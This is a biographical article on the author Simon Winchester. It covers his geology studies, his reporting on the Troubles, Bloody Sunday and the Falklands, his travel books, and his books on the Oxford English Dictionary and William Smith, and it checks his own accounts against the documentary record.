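# Simon Winchester: geologist, foreign correspondent and popular historian

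## From Oxford geology to reporting in Northern Ireland, 1944 to 1972

Simon Winchester (28 September 1944 – 3 November 2026) was a British-born author who trained as a geologist, worked as a newspaper correspondent for about thirty years and then became a bestselling popular historian. He is best known for *The Professor and the Madman* (1998), about William Chester Minor, a retired American army surgeon in the Broadmoor asylum. According to Shelf Awareness' *Rediscover* (2026), Minor became one of the most prolific contributors to the Oxford English Dictionary. Winchester died of a heart attack at 82.

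In *Perspective*, the NPR broadcaster Scott Simon (2026) singled out Bloody Sunday and Watergate from Winchester's long reporting career. The New York Institute for the Humanities' *Simon Winchester (1944–2026)* lists his bases as Belfast, Washington, New Delhi, Hong Kong and New York, and credits him with nearly thirty books. Most of the famous ones are narrative non-fiction, which is factual writing with characters, scenes and a plot. He told his own life in much the same way, and some documents survive from the early years to compare with his account.

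### School, Oxford and plate tectonics

Winchester's parents sent him to boarding school in Dorset when he was five. He later attended Hardye's School, also in Dorset, and spent a year hitchhiking around the United States. He had meant to join the navy, but colour blindness prevented it, according to *Tracking the Mapmaker* (2001), a Publishers Weekly profile for which he gave long interviews. In 1963 he began studying geology at St Catherine's College, Oxford.

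Plate tectonics was winning acceptance during the three years Winchester spent at Oxford. The theory holds that the Earth's outer shell consists of moving plates, whose motion causes most earthquakes and volcanoes. The idea that continents move was older. From 1912 the German meteorologist Alfred Wegener had argued that they once formed a single landmass, citing matching coastlines, rocks and fossils on both sides of the Atlantic. Most geologists rejected this, largely because nobody could name a force able to push a continent through solid ocean floor.

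In 1962 the American geologist Harry Hess proposed a solution in which the ocean floor moved too. He suggested that molten rock rises along mid-ocean ridges, hardens into new floor and spreads outwards on both sides. In September 1963, a few weeks before Winchester arrived at Oxford, Fred Vine and Drummond Matthews of Cambridge showed how to test this. Iron-bearing minerals in cooling lava take on the direction of the Earth's magnetic field, which has reversed many times. If Hess was right, the floor on either side of a ridge should carry matching stripes of normal and reversed magnetism. Surveys published in 1966, the year Winchester graduated, showed matching stripes across a ridge in the South Pacific, and within about two years most geologists had accepted the theory.

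Winchester writes in his later book *Krakatoa* that he also joined a student expedition to East Greenland, where thick basalts formed as the North Atlantic opened.

### Uganda and the letter from Morris

In 1966 the Canadian company Falconbridge Nickel Mines sent Winchester to western Uganda to look for copper in the mountains on the Congo border. "I wasn't very good at it," he told AAPG Explorer, the magazine of the American Association of Petroleum Geologists. But he had time to read in his tent, and there he read James Morris, later Jan Morris. As correspondent of The Times, Morris had accompanied the 1953 Everest expedition and got news of the ascent to London in time for the Queen's coronation. Winchester wrote to Morris asking how to become a writer, and after Morris replied, he left geology.

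He told that story for decades, and the versions differ. In the 2001 profile, the book that converted him was *Coronation Everest*, Morris's account of the expedition. He wrote to Morris asking, in essence, "Can I be you?", and three weeks later Morris replied that he had better come back to England and find a job on a newspaper. In the version he gave AAPG Explorer, Morris told him that if he was serious he must quit that day, not next week or next month, and he did. That version also gives his age as twenty, but he was twenty-one.

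In November 2020, Winchester found the letter in an old biscuit tin while clearing his attic. He described it in *Experience Everything*, an essay for The American Scholar written just after Morris's death. In this account, he had borrowed two of Morris's books from the library at Fort Portal. *Coronation Everest* was the "ripping tale", but *Oxford*, a quieter book about the university he had just left, made him decide to change careers. The letter is dated 7 September 1966. In the fragments he printed, Morris is glad Winchester enjoyed *Oxford*, fears being of little help, says there is no way to learn how to write, and suggests that "perhaps journalism" might suit him. Morris adds that everyone gets rejection slips, and that if Winchester can write, "no number of wives, babies or doubts will stop you".

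Morris's letter is kind and rather diffident. It supports the claim that Morris pointed Winchester towards newspapers, and also the later account of which book mattered, at least to the extent that Winchester had praised *Oxford* in his own letter. The passages he quoted don't include the order to resign on the spot. He quoted with gaps, so a blunter sentence could be missing, but an instruction to quit that day would be odd in a letter in which Morris apologises for not being much use. The urgency was more likely Winchester's own. He says in the essay that he packed up his tent and left Uganda later that week, and over years of retelling he could easily have turned a very quick decision into a command he received.

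Accounts of what followed are more consistent. According to AAPG Explorer, Winchester had assumed that an Oxford degree would get him in anywhere, but he spent almost a year being turned down. The American Scholar essay puts the gap at ten months, after which The Journal in Newcastle upon Tyne hired him as a reporter at 19 pounds and five shillings a week. He wrote to tell Morris, who was delighted and replied with two pages of advice, telling him not to learn shorthand or become cynical, and to "eventually try for The Guardian, a paper that gives writers their head". The two became close friends and later produced a book together.

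### Belfast and the death of Barney Watt

Winchester joined The Guardian in 1969 or 1970 (accounts differ). He worked first from Newcastle and then as its Northern Ireland correspondent, covering the Troubles, the conflict that lasted from the late 1960s to 1998. British soldiers had been on the streets there since 1969.

Reporters there depended heavily on the army for information about shootings, and local critics thought they depended on it far too much. The Derry socialist Eamonn McCann made the case most fully in his pamphlet *The British Press and Northern Ireland* (1972). He allowed that there were honourable exceptions, but his main complaint was about attribution. When a newspaper reported as fact that the IRA had organised a riot, he wanted it to say whether the reporter had seen this or had been told it by an army or police spokesman, so that readers would know when they were reading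 an allegation. He also criticised The Guardian, quoting a November 1970 editorial which said that an Irishman who threw a bomb at a marine was hoping to provoke "a Northern Irish Sharpeville", a reference to the South African police massacre of 1960.

McCann's section "The evidence which convicted Mr Watt" covers the case that involved Winchester. Soldiers shot dead Bernard "Barney" Watt, a 27-year-old from the Ardoyne district of Belfast, during a riot in February 1971. On 6 April Bernadette Devlin, the young civil rights campaigner who had entered Parliament two years before, attacked the press coverage in the House of Commons and described Winchester's part in reporting the death. Hansard (1971), the official record of Parliament, shows that on 7 July she asked ministers what compensation Watt's relatives would get, and on whose orders soldiers had stopped an ambulance in the Crumlin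 Road the night Watt was shot. The minister replied that there was no trace of any claim.

The facts about Watt took 46 years to establish. The first inquest, in July 1971, ended in an open verdict. At the second, the coroner Joseph McCrisken reviewed statements that soldiers had given to the military police in 1971 (*The Inquest Touching Upon the Death of Mr Bernard Watt*, 2017). Three soldiers described firing at a man who was throwing, or about to throw, a metal object with a lit fuse. Two said that the object exploded and blew him off his feet, and the third said that an explosion knocked him aside. The pathologist Jack Crane told the inquest that this was not a credible account of Watt's death. Two high-velocity bullets had hit Watt, but neither his body nor his clothes showed any sign of a blast.

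McCrisken found that Watt had left a club drunk, intending to join the riot, and that somebody had set off a nail bomb under an army vehicle. He could not determine what Watt was doing in his last moments or which soldier killed him. But he was satisfied that Watt belonged to no paramilitary group and was not the man with the explosive, and that the force used against him was not justified. He placed the shooting in Butler Street late on 5 February. Devlin's date of 6 February probably comes from the hospital, where a doctor confirmed the death at a quarter past midnight.

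So Devlin had good reason to keep pressing. The inquest does not settle how much Winchester was to blame, since McCrisken was not concerned with newspapers. Winchester's share of the blame depends on McCann's question about attribution. A reporter who writes that the army says a dead man threw a bomb is passing on an official claim, which may be all he can get on the night, but if he writes that the man threw it, he is vouching for the claim himself.

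### Bloody Sunday

Winchester was in the crowd in Derry on 30 January 1972, now known as Bloody Sunday, when British soldiers shot unarmed civilians after a civil rights march, so he could report first-hand. Thirteen people died that day; counts of fourteen include a wounded man who died months later.

The Guardian ran his report the next morning under the headline "13 killed as paratroops break riot". He reported the army's explanation that its men had fired in reply to snipers, but wrote that he had heard a single shot before the soldiers opened fire with their rifles. He could not be certain, he wrote, but he had the firm impression that the paratroopers might have fired needlessly into the crowd. He compared the scene afterwards to Sharpeville, as his paper's editorial had done fourteen months earlier, though this time the soldiers had done the killing.

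He then gave evidence to the first official inquiry, under Lord Widgery, the Lord Chief Justice. His testimony survives because the second inquiry, under Lord Saville, reprinted it. Winchester had been near the top of the Fahan Street steps, looking down on the open ground between two blocks of flats, the Rossville Flats and Joseph Place. He saw a soldier in front of Glenfada Park, across the road, fire four, five or six shots towards Joseph Place. Asked how he could tell the soldier was firing, he said he could see the man's arm jerking and the bangs came at the same moment. At about the same time two men fell and did not move. He thought the nearer one, in blue denim, was about 18; the other wore a brown overcoat and might have been older. He had a fairly good look at the nearer man and saw no weapon on either.

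He also volunteered that he did not believe the soldier he was watching had shot the two men, because the soldier was firing in a different direction.

In the *Widgery Report*, Lord Widgery considered whether each of the dead had carried a firearm or a bomb. He cleared the army, though he thought some of the shooting bordered on the reckless. According to a summary on CAIN, an online archive of the conflict, he blamed the organisers of the march and the IRA, which he said had fired first.

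Winchester testified again in 2001, this time before Saville in Derry's Guildhall. The Publishers Weekly interviewer was in the room and found him tentative at first. Lawyers asked whether he had gone east or west along a particular street, and whether a noise he remembered was a machine gun or a helicopter. When he said he had feared that his green Barbour jacket might make him look like an IRA man, a journalist in the press box sniggered. According to the Irish Examiner's *Ex-Guardian journalist tells inquiry of shots*, he also described falling to his knees as a soldier deliberately fired at him and chips of masonry flew from the wall above.

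Saville, Hoyt and Toohey (2010), in *Report of the Bloody Sunday Inquiry*, quoted the 1972 transcript when they assessed what Winchester had seen from the steps. They concluded that he "probably saw" the same soldier as Father Bradley, a priest sheltering at the end of Glenfada Park whose detailed account they found convincing. They also concluded that this soldier fired before the shots that hit people on the open ground, where army gunfire killed Patrick Doherty and Bernard McGuigan and wounded Patrick Campbell and Daniel McGowan. That fits Winchester's refusal to connect the soldier with the two men who fell. Other details fit less well, since he described the shots and the falls as happening at about the same time, and none of those four casualties was a teenager. These are ordinary errors for a man under fire, and they don't undermine the main point of his evidence.

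On the larger question, the inquiry supported his first report. Those shot were civilians. The Nation's *Bloody Sunday's Architects* called them "stone-throwers at worst" and criticized Saville for clearing the senior commanders and finding fault only with the paratroopers' battalion commander, Lieutenant Colonel Derek Wilford, for exceeding his orders.

### *In Holy Terror*

Winchester stayed in Northern Ireland for part of 1972 and witnessed the "Hour of Terror" on the afternoon of 21 July, when the IRA set off some twenty bombs across Belfast. The Guardian's headline the next day reported eleven dead, but the accepted figure is now nine. According to Shelf Awareness, these bombings and Bloody Sunday inspired his first book, *In Holy Terror*, an account of reporting the Troubles. Faber and Faber published it in 1975, after The Guardian had moved him to Washington.

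## Foreign correspondent and travel writer, 1972 to 1997

### Washington, New Delhi and Hong Kong

The Guardian moved Winchester to Washington in 1972, the year of the Watergate burglary, and he was still there in August 1974 when Richard Nixon resigned over the cover-up. Encyclopedia.com's *Winchester, Simon*, which has the fullest list of his jobs, ends this posting in 1976, but Shelf Awareness places him there at the start of Jimmy Carter's presidency in January 1977. His next post was New Delhi, where he worked for The Guardian from 1977 to 1979. Carnegie Corporation's *Simon Winchester* lists the Soviet-backed coup in Afghanistan among his main stories of the decade.

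In 1979 Winchester returned to Washington as chief US correspondent of the Daily Mail, and in 1981 he joined The Sunday Times as a senior feature writer. Publishers Weekly also credits him with covering the creation of Bangladesh (1971), the Jonestown massacre in Guyana (1978), the assassination of the Egyptian president Anwar Sadat (1981) and the fall of Ferdinand Marcos in the Philippines (1986). He was based in Belfast when he covered Bangladesh and in New Delhi when he covered Guyana, so his editors evidently sent him far from his base for big stories.

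In 1985 he went freelance and moved to Hong Kong. He became Asia-Pacific editor of Condé Nast Traveler, an American magazine that began in 1987. He told Powell's, the Portland bookshop, in 2001 that the magazine had been adventurous in its early days. For one article he ordered a suit from Anderson & Sheppard, Prince Charles's tailors in London, and paid a Hong Kong tailor much less to copy it. The Fashion Institute of Technology in New York compared the suits without knowing which was which, and preferred the copy. Anderson & Sheppard sued him and lost.

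Jules Smith writes in *Simon Winchester*, the British Council's critical overview, that Winchester was a foreign correspondent for more than thirty years. His newspaper staff jobs, from Newcastle in 1967 to The Sunday Times in 1985, cover only about eighteen years. His freelance reporting up to the handover of Hong Kong in 1997 brings the total to thirty.

### The Falklands and the arrest

In 1982 Winchester became a news story himself. The Sunday Times had sent him to the Falkland Islands, a British colony in the South Atlantic that Argentina claimed as the Malvinas, in case Argentina invaded, though Shelf Awareness writes that he "happened to be" there when it did. He described how he got the assignment in CPJ's *Dangerous Assignments 20th Anniversary* (2001), an essay for the Committee to Protect Journalists. He was working in India when the newspaper called him back to London, and he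 assumed there was a problem with his expenses. Instead, his editor told him that British and Argentine warships were facing each other off South Georgia, another British island, and that the Falklands might be next.

He flew to Buenos Aires that afternoon. The only person he knew there was an old school friend who worked undercover at the British embassy. Winchester asked him whether he could get to the islands. The friend said he could, but doubted it would be easy to get back. Winchester wrote the friend's name and home telephone number in his notebook and flew to Port Stanley, the capital. The Argentine navy landed two days later, on 2 April. The invaders let him go on reporting for three days, then expelled him. He thought they had let him continue because his accounts of their orderly behaviour were good publicity.

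Back in Argentina he joined Ian Mather, the defence correspondent of The Observer, and the photographer Tony Prime. All three worked for Sunday papers, so they had time to travel, and they set off for the military bases of the far south. The two reporters later disagreed about who had told them this was safe. In Winchester's essay, General Leopoldo Galtieri, the head of the military junta, lifted Winchester off his feet and shouted, "Fear nothing! You can go anywhere". Mather wrote an account for The Observer, and a copy survives as News Sniffer's *I was held as a Falklands war spy in the Argentinian Alcatraz*. He remembered Galtieri's press secretary waving his arms at a palace reception and answering, "Anywhere you like."

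They also gave different reasons for the trip, though both may well be true. Winchester wrote that they wanted to describe Argentina's preparations for war. Mather wrote that they hoped to find a pilot to fly them to the islands, and that at Río Grande they almost persuaded one to take them in the provincial government's Learjet.

On 13 April armed men from the navy arrested them at the airport in Ushuaia, the most southerly town in Argentina, where they were waiting for a flight north. Winchester's essay treats his notebook as the decisive evidence, because it contained the telephone number of a man who really was a spy, but the navy had other grounds for suspicion. According to NZPA-Reuter's *Journalists seek colleagues’ release*, the three were accused of photographing the air and naval base at Río Grande, and their passports did not show that they were journalists. An Argentine admiral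 said that Winchester's notebook contained detailed references to Mirage and Dagger fighters, and that one of the men had watched aircraft through binoculars while another took notes.

Any defence correspondent might have done the same, but Mather admitted that he had not grasped how being a citizen of the enemy state made this war different from others he had covered. They faced 11 to 30 years in prison if convicted.

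### Seventy-seven days in Ushuaia

The three men shared a cramped cell on a corridor with about 26 other prisoners. On the first evening a cell door opened for a moment and three apples rolled towards them, a present from a Chilean businessman who was in prison for stealing whisky.

Winchester wrote about prison quite cheerfully. He recalled a chicken-feet soup with particular horror, but thought that anyone who had been to an English boarding school could feel fairly at home in a cell. Mather's account is darker. On 2 May a British submarine sank the Ushuaia-based cruiser General Belgrano, killing 323 men. Furious guards stripped the cell and took the shortwave radio on which the three had been following the war. People were yelling in the street, and Mather feared most that a mob would tear him to pieces.

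Many people tried to get the prisoners released. Hansard (1982) records the Foreign Secretary, Francis Pym, telling Parliament on 4 May that Britain had asked the Swiss embassy to seek access to them and find out whether Argentina might move them to Buenos Aires. The Swiss consul brought a Bible and some chocolate, and Winchester found the chocolate more comforting. The Observer and The Sunday Times each sent a colleague to Argentina, and more than 100 foreign correspondents in Buenos Aires signed a petition. The Pope and the UN Secretary-General wrote or spoke to the junta, as did the American broadcaster Walter Cronkite on behalf of the recently founded Committee to Protect Journalists.

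Mather believed that this campaign, which included more than 600 telegrams to the judge, kept the guards from harming them. The protection mattered because naval intelligence had been responsible for many of the atrocities of Argentina's "dirty war", in which thousands of people disappeared. But the three stayed in prison until the fighting was over. British troops retook Port Stanley on 14 June, and about two weeks later the judge granted bail. The Press' *Court frees journalists* (1982) put the sum at 300 million pesos, then about 20,000 New Zealand dollars, which Winchester later called insultingly small.

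The Christian Science Monitor's *3 U.K. journalists released on bail by Argentine court* (1982) dates the arrest to 13 April and the release to Tuesday 29 June, which matches the 77 days that Winchester always cited. The NZPA-Reuter report put the arrest two days later, and a chronology attached to Mather's article gives 17 June as the release date. Both are probably mistakes. Learning on Screen's *Journalists released from Argentina* (1982) records Winchester giving an interview at Gatwick Airport by 30 June. The case never went to trial and lapsed after seven years, and Mather wrote that he was officially neither guilty nor innocent.

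Winchester had kept a diary throughout, and Chatto & Windus published it in 1983 as *Prison Diary, Argentina*. According to Lume Books, it records daily life among murderers, drunks and a cattle rustler, and includes some of the letters that friends and strangers sent him. He added an account of how he came to be arrested and of a second visit to the Falklands after the war.

Winchester returned to the story in *Atlantic* (2010), mainly to tell how it ended for Juan Carlos Grieco, the naval officer he called his jailer. After Argentina's defeat, Grieco lost his rank, spent about a year in the same prison and then sold soap door to door. According to the CPJ essay, Grieco wrote to Winchester twelve years later, invited him back to Tierra del Fuego, met him at the airport and said, "I am sorry for what happened. Let us try to be friends."

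The apology is grander in Winchester's talk about the book, which Carnegie Council's *Atlantic* (2010) reproduces. In this version it comes at the end of a dinner of king crab and at least two bottles of Malbec, and Grieco has tears in his eyes. He is sorry in particular for once bursting into the cell, exulting that Argentina had sunk a British destroyer, HMS Sheffield. He says no sailor likes to see another ship go down, because "there is a brotherhood of the sea".

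Grieco may have apologised twice, and Winchester may have left the dinner out of the shorter essay. A more serious omission is that Winchester did not mention the Belgrano in the talk. An Argentine missile hit the Sheffield on 4 May, two days after the Belgrano sank. (Winchester gave the date as 10 May, when the Sheffield finally sank.) According to Mather's article, officers from the Belgrano had been at Grieco's house the night before the ship sailed, and he was on the dockside when the bodies came home. In Winchester's version, Grieco swaggers until defeat humbles him. By Mather's account, he had just lost people he knew. Winchester's story is also neater in having a single jailer, who locks him up and later repents. Mather wrote that Grieco was the intelligence officer handling the case and that a civilian named José Barrozo ran the prison.

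### Three journeys through history

In the same year as the diary, Winchester published *Stones of Empire*, a book on the buildings of British India. His old mentor Jan Morris wrote the text and Winchester took the photographs. In each of his own travel books of the next thirteen years, he chose a route, followed it as literally as he could, and told the history of each place when he got there.

*Outposts* (1985) covers what was left of the British Empire. According to Publishers Weekly's *The Sun Never Sets*, a review of the American edition, the idea came from his imprisonment, and the journey took three years and covered 100,000 miles. He visited the remaining colonies and compared the history of British rule in each with what he found there. Gibraltar had 30 miles of tunnels containing a Catholic church, a pub and a fish-and-chip shop. Pitcairn was nearly empty, and the Cayman Islands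 were a tax haven. On St Helena he noticed that people swapped their v's and w's, like Sam Weller in Dickens.

His most awkward stop was Diego Garcia in the Indian Ocean. Britain had removed the islanders in the late 1960s and early 1970s so that the United States could build a military base there, and it did not allow visitors. Winchester arrived in a chartered yacht and pretended it was in trouble. The ruse was worth trying because the secrecy was part of what he had to report about the colony. He stayed in the bay for about two days and briefly got ashore before officials escorted him off. The British authorities told him to leave and not come back.

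For *Korea* (1988) he walked about 300 miles through South Korea to the border with the North, using American aerial navigation maps bought in Covent Garden. Because he was on foot, he could not skip the dull or embarrassing parts. He describes fishing villages, bars and brothels, a ginseng factory, American bases, Buddhist monks, and women diving for abalone. He explains Korean customs as he comes to need them, so the reader learns about loss of face, for instance, when he does.

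The method works best in *The River at the Center of the World* (1996), because Winchester uses the route to make an argument. He travelled up the Yangtze, which is nearly 4,000 miles long, from the modern coast towards the headwaters in Tibetan country. As the subtitle, *A Journey up the Yangtze and Back in Chinese Time*, explains, the farther inland he went, the older the China he wrote about. He also had a Chinese guide to contradict him, and she kept quarrelling with him about how Britain had treated her country. Near the end he camped through a violent hailstorm, found the source close to a lamasery, and lit a cigar he had been saving.

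Reviewers liked these books. In Library Journal, Harold Otness praised *Outposts* for its mixture of "political reporting, colonial history, and vivid travel writing", and the Los Angeles Times reviewer Anthony Day called the Yangtze book a home run. Both verdicts come from *Winchester, Simon*, which quotes little except praise. In a more balanced overview for the British Council, Smith thought *Outposts* probably the best of the travel books and admired Winchester's eye for detail, but found the prose "more workmanlike than romantic".

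The clearest complaint was about *Pacific Rising* (1991), in which Winchester argued that a new, non-Western civilisation was emerging around the Pacific. The Economist found it "unfailingly entertaining" but thought he had trouble applying his analogies to so many different cultures, and Library Journal's reviewer agreed. Smith describes the book as a set of separate essays, ranging from teak bandits in Sarawak to a gang leader in East Los Angeles. The book didn't follow a single road or river, so Winchester had to connect the material with a thesis, which was weaker than his reporting.

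### Books that nobody bought

Winchester's books were well reviewed but sold poorly. He spent about 18 months travelling for *Pacific Rising* and told the Carnegie Council audience that it was "something of a commercial failure". He said he had backed the wrong ocean. He added that *American Heartbeat* (1976), his book about the American Midwest, had sold just 12 copies, or perhaps 13, since he had seen another on eBay. The figure is a joke, though sales were presumably disappointing. He liked to say that one buyer was the American travel writer William Least Heat-Moon. When the Powell's interviewer doubted this, Winchester insisted that Heat-Moon's agent had rung to tell him.

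In the same interview he explained why he had thought his career was in trouble by 1996. Publishers were paying for "exotic trips" and getting books that nobody bothered to read, which seemed to go "straight from the typewriter to the remainder tables". He did not expect them to keep paying as publishing became more concerned with costs. He was also in his fifties, with "all the Sebastian Jungers snapping at your heels", and wondered what he would do if he could no longer write books and was too old for journalism.

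This account includes some hindsight. He said that these doubts came as he was beginning the Yangtze book, but it was published that year, so either the doubts must have started earlier or the book was further along. Junger made his name with *The Perfect Storm* only in 1997. The economics are still believable, because two years on a river or an ocean cost far more than two years in a library, and Winchester had no bestseller to help cover the expense.

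Publishers gave Winchester a large sum to buy an 850-ton tramp steamer for a book about a vanishing way of life at sea. He and six friends ran the ship around the world as a working cargo vessel. He was still working on the project when he came across the subject of *The Professor and the Madman*.

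## The dictionary and geology books, 1998 to 2005

### A footnote about Dr Minor

Winchester was reading *Chasing the Sun*, Jonathon Green's history of dictionary makers, in the bath one morning when he came to a footnote about W. C. Minor. Green began it by saying that readers would of course know the story of the deranged American murderer who had contributed to the OED, but Winchester didn't. He told Powell's that his publisher at the time called it only "a magazine article" and told him not to waste his time. He nearly gave up the idea, but Larry Ashmead, an editor at HarperCollins in New York, read the proposal and championed it.

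He also told Powell's that no one had ever written the story, which is an exaggeration. Elisabeth Murray had told it in *Caught in the Web of Words* (1977), her biography of her grandfather James Murray, the dictionary's chief editor, though she gave Minor only a few pages.

Minor had been a surgeon in the Union army during the American Civil War. He came to believe that men were breaking into his room at night to harm him. In February 1872 he ran into the street in Lambeth, south London, and shot dead George Merrett, a brewery worker on his way to work. A jury found him not guilty because he was insane, and the authorities sent him to Broadmoor. He spent his army pension on old books.

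### What Minor sent to Oxford

The Philological Society of London had started planning the dictionary in 1857. To show the whole history of each word, its members needed dated examples of people using it, so they asked volunteers to read books and copy useful sentences onto slips of paper. Each slip had the word in the corner, followed by the date, author, title, page and quotation. Murray, a schoolmaster who became editor in 1879, worked with his assistants in an iron shed. They sorted the slips for a word by meaning and then by date before writing the definitions.

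After Winchester's book appeared, up to twenty readers a week wrote to complain that he had used "fulsome" to mean extravagant when it meant disgusting. He answered that words change meaning, and that the OED prints dated quotations to show how. In the Middle Ages, "fulsome" meant abundant.

The system's weakness was that volunteers noticed odd words and passed over common ones. Murray complained that he had about fifty slips for "abusion" and fewer than five for "abuse". Minor instead indexed the interesting words in each of his books, asked the editors which words they were working on, and sent quotations for those. Murray reported in the late 1890s that Minor had supplied 12,000 quotations in two years.

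Minor sent the dictionary quotations, and the editors wrote the definitions. The introduction to the Powell's interview makes a common mistake by crediting him with more than 10,000 "definitions". Sarah Ogilvie, a former OED editor who traced the volunteers through Murray's address books for *The Dictionary People* (2023), ranked him fourth by number of slips, with 62,720, far behind Thomas Austin's 165,061. But a slip that arrived while Murray was stuck on the word it illustrated was more useful to him than one that sat in a pigeonhole for years, so Winchester had good grounds for treating Minor as exceptional.

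### The meeting that never happened

Winchester called the book *The Surgeon of Crowthorne* in Britain, after the village next to Broadmoor. Ashmead wanted another title for the American edition, because "No one here knows what the hell a Crowthorne is." Winchester objected that Murray was not a professor, but the book came out in America as *The Professor and the Madman*.

The book opens with a famous account of Murray's first visit to Minor. Murray has corresponded with Minor for years and thinks he is a country doctor with time on his hands. He takes the train to Crowthorne, where a carriage drives him to a large brick mansion, and he greets the dignified man behind the desk as Dr Minor. The man explains that he is the governor of an asylum and that Minor is an inmate.

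Winchester introduces this as a popular myth, but he tells it in full detail and does not correct it until much later in the book. The American journalist Hayden Church had put the story into circulation in 1915. Using a letter that Murray wrote in 1902, Winchester shows that the librarian of Harvard, Justin Winsor, had told Murray about "poor Dr Minor" during a visit to Oxford, so Murray knew whom he was going to see when he first went to Broadmoor in January 1891.

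This is fair, since an attentive reader learns the truth. It also lets Winchester both tell the legend and debunk it, but a reader who stops halfway will go on believing the legend.

The rest of the book was solidly researched. According to the British Council overview, Winchester used newspaper reports, court transcripts and secret psychiatric files, and he hoped Minor's life would serve as "some kind of prism" for the history of English lexicography. The book became a New York Times bestseller, and by 2001 Publishers Weekly was calling it a "runaway bestseller". Winchester had joked that an earlier book sold 12 copies, and this success changed his career. He told Powell's that he asked himself why he shouldn't keep writing about historical subjects.

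He returned to the dictionary in *The Meaning of Everything* (2003), which tells the full story of the project, starting with the dinner that celebrated its completion in 1928. This time he focuses on Murray and his colleagues, though some of the material repeats the earlier book. Oxford University Press, which publishes the OED, also published this book, so it is close to an authorised history.

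Mel Gibson's company bought the film rights to the Minor book in 1998. The film came out only in 2019, after a legal dispute among its makers, and the director, Farhad Safinia, was credited under a pseudonym. Gibson played Murray and Sean Penn played Minor. Merrett's widow did visit Minor in Broadmoor, but the film turns her visits into a love story.

### How William Smith mapped what he couldn't see

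Winchester returned to geology, the subject of his degree, for his next historical book. *The Map That Changed the World* (2001) is a biography of William Smith, a blacksmith's son born in Oxfordshire in 1769, who published a geological map of England and Wales in 1815. His British publishers kept "geology" out of the subtitle because they feared it would put readers off. Winchester told AAPG Explorer that he had never expected to sell more than 100 copies, but the book became a bestseller in Britain before the American edition came out.

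Smith learned surveying on the job, and in the 1790s he worked on the Somerset Coal Canal. Torrens (2015) reports in *William “Strata” Smith* that digging began in July 1795 along two roughly parallel valleys about two miles apart. Both cuttings went through the same gently sloping strata (rock layers, each laid down in one period) in the same order. On 5 January 1796 Smith noted that fossils could identify the strata. This was the breakthrough, because many strata of different ages look alike.

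Suppose a quarry has a layer of clay full of one kind of ammonite, a coiled fossil shellfish, lying on a crumbly limestone with a fatter kind. Thirty miles away, a riverbank has clay and limestone with the same two ammonites in the same order. Smith would conclude that these were the same two strata, even though fields covered everything in between. He could then work out where they ran. If the limestone reaches the surface at the quarry and slopes down to the east by one foot in every hundred, it should be about 264 feet down five miles to the east, under level ground. A surveyor who repeats this for enough places can colour in a map of a whole country, including the parts where nobody has dug.

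Smith's knowledge of fossils was also worth money. Near Bruton in Somerset, investors were digging for coal in rocks that looked promising. In March 1805 Smith told them from the fossils that they were in the wrong strata and would never reach coal, but they kept digging until 1810.

### Was it the first geological map?

Winchester was wrong to tell AAPG Explorer that Smith's map was the "first-ever geologic map of anywhere". Christopher Packe's 1743 chart of East Kent distinguished chalk districts, stone hills and clay hills, as Bailey described in *Prelude*, the opening of a history of the British Geological Survey. Three years later Jean-Étienne Guettard presented two maps in Paris, one covering much of France and England and the other western Europe as far as Iceland. Bailey called Guettard's maps primitive, and they recorded surface materials without working out the order of the strata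 underneath. But in 1811 Georges Cuvier and Alexandre Brongniart published a map of the country around Paris that used the succession of strata and their fossils. Smith had the idea earlier and coloured a small map of the Bath area in 1799, but Cuvier and Brongniart published first.

The smaller claim that nobody before Smith had mapped the strata of a whole country in such detail holds up. The French geologist d'Aubuisson de Voisins wrote in 1819 that Smith had done alone for all of England what eminent mineralogists had taken half a century to do for a small part of Germany.

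The Geological Society of London gave Smith its first Wollaston Medal in 1831 for being the first to discover and teach how to identify strata by their fossils. Someone then inserted "in this country" into the minutes, limiting the claim that he was first. The historian Gordon Herries Davies suspected that George Bellas Greenough, the Society's first president, did this to belittle Smith, according to Morgan (2007) in the magazine Geoscientist. Morgan added that the change may only have reflected uncertainty about earlier work in Germany.

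Reviewers noticed Winchester's enthusiasm. In the London Review of Books' *The Map that Changed the World*, the palaeontologist Richard Fortey admired how he had pieced together the making of the 1799 map and found only trivial errors. The Christian Science Monitor's *The geologist and the mapmaker* said that his zeal to restore Smith's reputation had biased his judgment of the science, and criticized his claim that geology "underpins all knowledge, all understanding". Publishers Weekly's *The Map That Changed the World* praised his "fictionalized, internal dialogue". A historian would probably consider it a fault, since Smith left diaries and an unfinished autobiography, and readers may not be able to tell Smith's recorded thoughts from those Winchester invented.

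### Did snobbery ruin Smith?

Winchester's explanation of Smith's misfortunes was class. Because Smith was low-born, he told AAPG Explorer, others dismissed his work and plagiarised it, and this bankrupted him and sent him to debtors' prison. He was subtler with Powell's. Old landed families such as the Duke of Bedford's had liked Smith and helped him, he said, and the villains were "arriviste aristocrats like George Bellas Greenough". (Greenough was no aristocrat. He had inherited his money from his grandfather, a self-made apothecary.)

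Class certainly helped keep Smith out of the Geological Society, founded in 1807. Morgan points out that Smith probably couldn't have afforded the 15 shillings for its monthly dinners, or the half-guinea fine for missing one, and that as a Londoner he wasn't eligible for honorary membership. None of the three leading practical geologists of the day was a fellow. Smith complained in 1816 that one class of men possessed the theory of geology and another the practice.

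The plagiarism charge is harder to judge. Greenough edited a rival map for the Society, and Hawley and Lam (2020) answered Winchester by name in *Greenough's World*. The Society had appointed a map committee in 1809, when Smith's project seemed to have stalled, and Greenough had a first draft by 1812, three years before Smith published. Greenough collected observations from many people, and Hawley and Lam consider his map more detailed and accurate than Smith's. Both have ties to the Society, Lam as its archivist, so they are not neutral, but the dates support their account.

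Greenough's defence is weaker. He wrote in 1820 that he had not seen Smith's map until its publication and had made very limited use of it since. He said the two maps agreed "because both are correct". Fortey called this sophistry. The Geological Society's *William Smith* shows some of Greenough's working papers, and he clearly studied Smith closely. In November 1818 he wrote on one sheet of his copy of the 1815 map that it could be "of no further use", which suggests that he had used it before. Notes with his draft map of Wiltshire, dated a month after Smith published a map of that county, describe Smith as more correct there than another geologist, William Buckland. Greenough had his own project, but he used Smith's work to improve it and gave Smith far too little credit.

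But the rival map can't have put Smith in prison, because he was in the King's Bench from 11 June to 31 August 1819 and Greenough's map didn't go on sale until 1 May 1820. At most, knowing that it was coming may have discouraged some people from buying Smith's. Greenough's map also sold poorly, and according to the Geological Society's *Aftermath of the Map* it sold fewer copies than Smith's.

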